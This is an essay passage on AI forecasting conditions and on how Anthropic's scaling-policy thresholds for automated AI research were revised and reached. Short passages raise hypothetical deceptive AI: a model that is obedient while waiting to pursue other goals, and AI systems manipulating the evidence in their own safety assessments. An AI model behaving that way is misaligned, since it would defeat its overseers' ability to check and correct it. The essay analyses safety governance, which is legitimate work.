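One of its thresholds is for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic would reach it with models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also reach it if three things held at once:

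- Anthropic observes *or expects* AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate.
- Automated research is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- Progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

Doubling means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, which multiplies their combined effect by nine. At double speed, a year would multiply it by 81. The new rate has to be double both the rate the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.

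Anthropic has changed this policy often since 2023. The original version required stronger safeguards once an AI could copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024 the company downgraded that trigger to a "checkpoint" that only prompts more testing, saying it no longer thought the ability, at the level it had chosen, was dangerous enough to require them. The same update added the threshold for AI research, which the company has since reworded several times.

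Two of those rewordings matter a lot. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress, not doubling how much its researchers get done. By Cotra's estimate, doubling progress takes roughly a tenfold increase in what researchers get done, so on the other reading AI would have crossed the threshold much sooner. In July the company added that steady or slowing progress wouldn't count, even if AI was all that kept it from slowing further. So if progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI restores it to that rate, Anthropic hasn't crossed the threshold, even though AI has doubled the rate of progress. The company explained both changes in public and admitted that the threshold, which is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize".

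Anthropic made its biggest change on February 24, 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company dropped its pledge to stop training models that passed a threshold unless it could be certain they would be safe. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. It now promises to delay for safety's sake only when it has a clear lead in highly capable AI or when all its competitors in such AI have strong protections, though it remains free to pause in other situations.

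Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Earlier in the essay, he noted that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, had not been at Anthropic when it made the commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defense written in a personal capacity, replied that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. The writer conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise.

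This isn't goalpost moving by the five questions, because the company announced the change and gave reasons. The timing is awkward, though. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had written on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". A pledge is most useful when keeping it starts to require sacrifice, and Anthropic gave this one up at about that point. In its explanation, Anthropic wrote that the race it feared had "not yet arisen".

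### How Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold

Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two "seems plausible". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

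METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes, though, that most relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed it by then. Anthropic's public statement was probably true, but it hid how close the call was, which is a serious fault in a report meant to let outsiders judge the risk.

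Zinner traced what happened next through the documents Anthropic filed to sell shares. On October 26, the company warned investors that it might not notice a big acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it admitted that this had already happened. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

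The phrase "observe or expect" allows this with good reason, because benchmark scores lag behind the pace of research and a company that waits for them will act late. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than an observation. METR had to leave Anthropic's forecasts for future models out of its public assessment, and the filing didn't name the models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expected. Four days before the filing, Cotra had already concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold on the evidence so far.

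Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to log and analyze all critical AI development, run ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically and publish reports that outsiders review, but it does not oblige the company to stop. Anthropic went further on November 30, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A pause in releases limits misuse by customers, but much of the danger from automated research would arise inside the company, where a model can help build its successor without being released.

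### The two camps side by side

The table has five entries from skeptics, six from risk advocates and three from Anthropic. Some are forecasts, because many people said what they expected but not what would worry or reassure them.

| Speaker | Condition or forecast | Date | Met or not | Response | Change admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni | Prepare for superintelligence if a "canary" dies | 2020 | Partly met | Supports precautions | Hasn't said which canaries are dead |
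| Barnett and Besiroglu | AI reaches at most one of seven milestones by 2026 | 2022 | Failed | Conceded early | Yes |
| Caplan | AI won't get A's on five of six exams by 2029 | 2023 | Failing so far | Accepted the grades, kept the bet | Yes |
| LeCun | First, a hint of how to design something smarter than a cat | 2024 | No agreed measure | None needed yet | No change |
| Marcus | AI can't do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | 2024 | Open | Published changes to the terms in advance | Yes |
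| Yudkowsky | AI passes quickly through the human range | 2008 | Failed | Conceded in 2025 | Yes, late |
| Yudkowsky | Algorithms matter much more than hardware | 2008 | Failed so far | Blamed researchers' limits | Partly |
| MIRI's writers | Specifying human values is hard | 2007–2017 | Partly contradicted | Put less emphasis on it | Mostly denied |
| Christiano | Olympiad gold would raise his odds of a hard takeoff | 2021–2022 | Met in 2025 | Confirmed losing the bet | Yes |
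| Soares | AI passes certain thresholds without a sharp left turn | 2022 | Nobody can score it | None | No change |
| Lifland and colleagues | Under 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | August 2026 | Happened, by their estimate | Said their model was wrong | Yes |
| Anthropic | No training past a threshold without assured safety | 2023 | Not met, by its own account | Dropped the pledge in 2026 | Yes |
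| Anthropic | Strong safeguards before selling models like Mythos | April 2026 | Arguably met | Sold a restricted version | No change |
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | 2024, reworded to July 2026 | Met in November 2026, by expectation | Promised reports, paused general releases | Yes |

People on both sides who gave numbers and dates mostly admitted it when they were wrong. Precise terms leave less room for argument. But people who are willing to bet in public may also be more willing to concede, so pressing a vaguer writer for numbers might not make that writer more candid.

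### Abilities and motives

The skeptics in the table mostly named tasks AI would have to perform, and anyone can check whether a program gets an A. Advocates worry mainly about an AI's goals, which are harder to check because an obedient AI may be trying to help or may be waiting for a chance to pursue something else. Advocates therefore have a good reason for finding it harder to write their conditions.

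The skeptics' conditions are easier to check partly because they measure capability rather than danger. A skeptic can therefore lose every bet about capability and still reasonably think the machines will be harmless.

Advocates can write checkable conditions about an AI's motives if they accept imperfect evidence, as Kovarik did. They could name in advance which results from the experiments with planted goals and unfamiliar settings would reassure them. They should probably do this soon. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI systems do much of the research behind a safety assessment, people will have to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. Its August report already included Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk that Claude is misaligned.

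### The costs of being wrong

Advocates often say it would be worse for skeptics to be wrong than for advocates to be, because people can speed AI up again after a needless slowdown but can't recover from extinction.

Suppose a delay loses 1 unit of value, extinction loses 1,000, and the delay would cut the chance of extinction by a fifth. The delay is worth it if the chance of extinction without it is above 0.5 percent, because 0.005 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 1. If other companies carry on and the delay cuts the chance by only a hundredth, the chance has to be above 10 percent. The unequal losses favor caution, but how strongly depends on whether the caution would work. Anthropic relied on this point when it dropped its pledge.

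The harm from needless delay isn't fully reversible either. Amodei went into AI because he thought it would speed up medicine, and a treatment that arrives late can't help people who have already died. Some proposed precautions are also dangerous themselves, including Yudkowsky's proposed airstrikes on data centers.

If wrongly relaxing would do more harm than wrongly worrying, an advocate can reasonably demand very strong evidence before relaxing. The advocate should still specify that evidence, since even someone who wants to be 99 percent sure can say what would get them there. The same difference in harm means that a skeptic's condition for alarm is useful only if it can be met while there is still time to act. Etzioni left the full Turing test off his list because it would be met too late.
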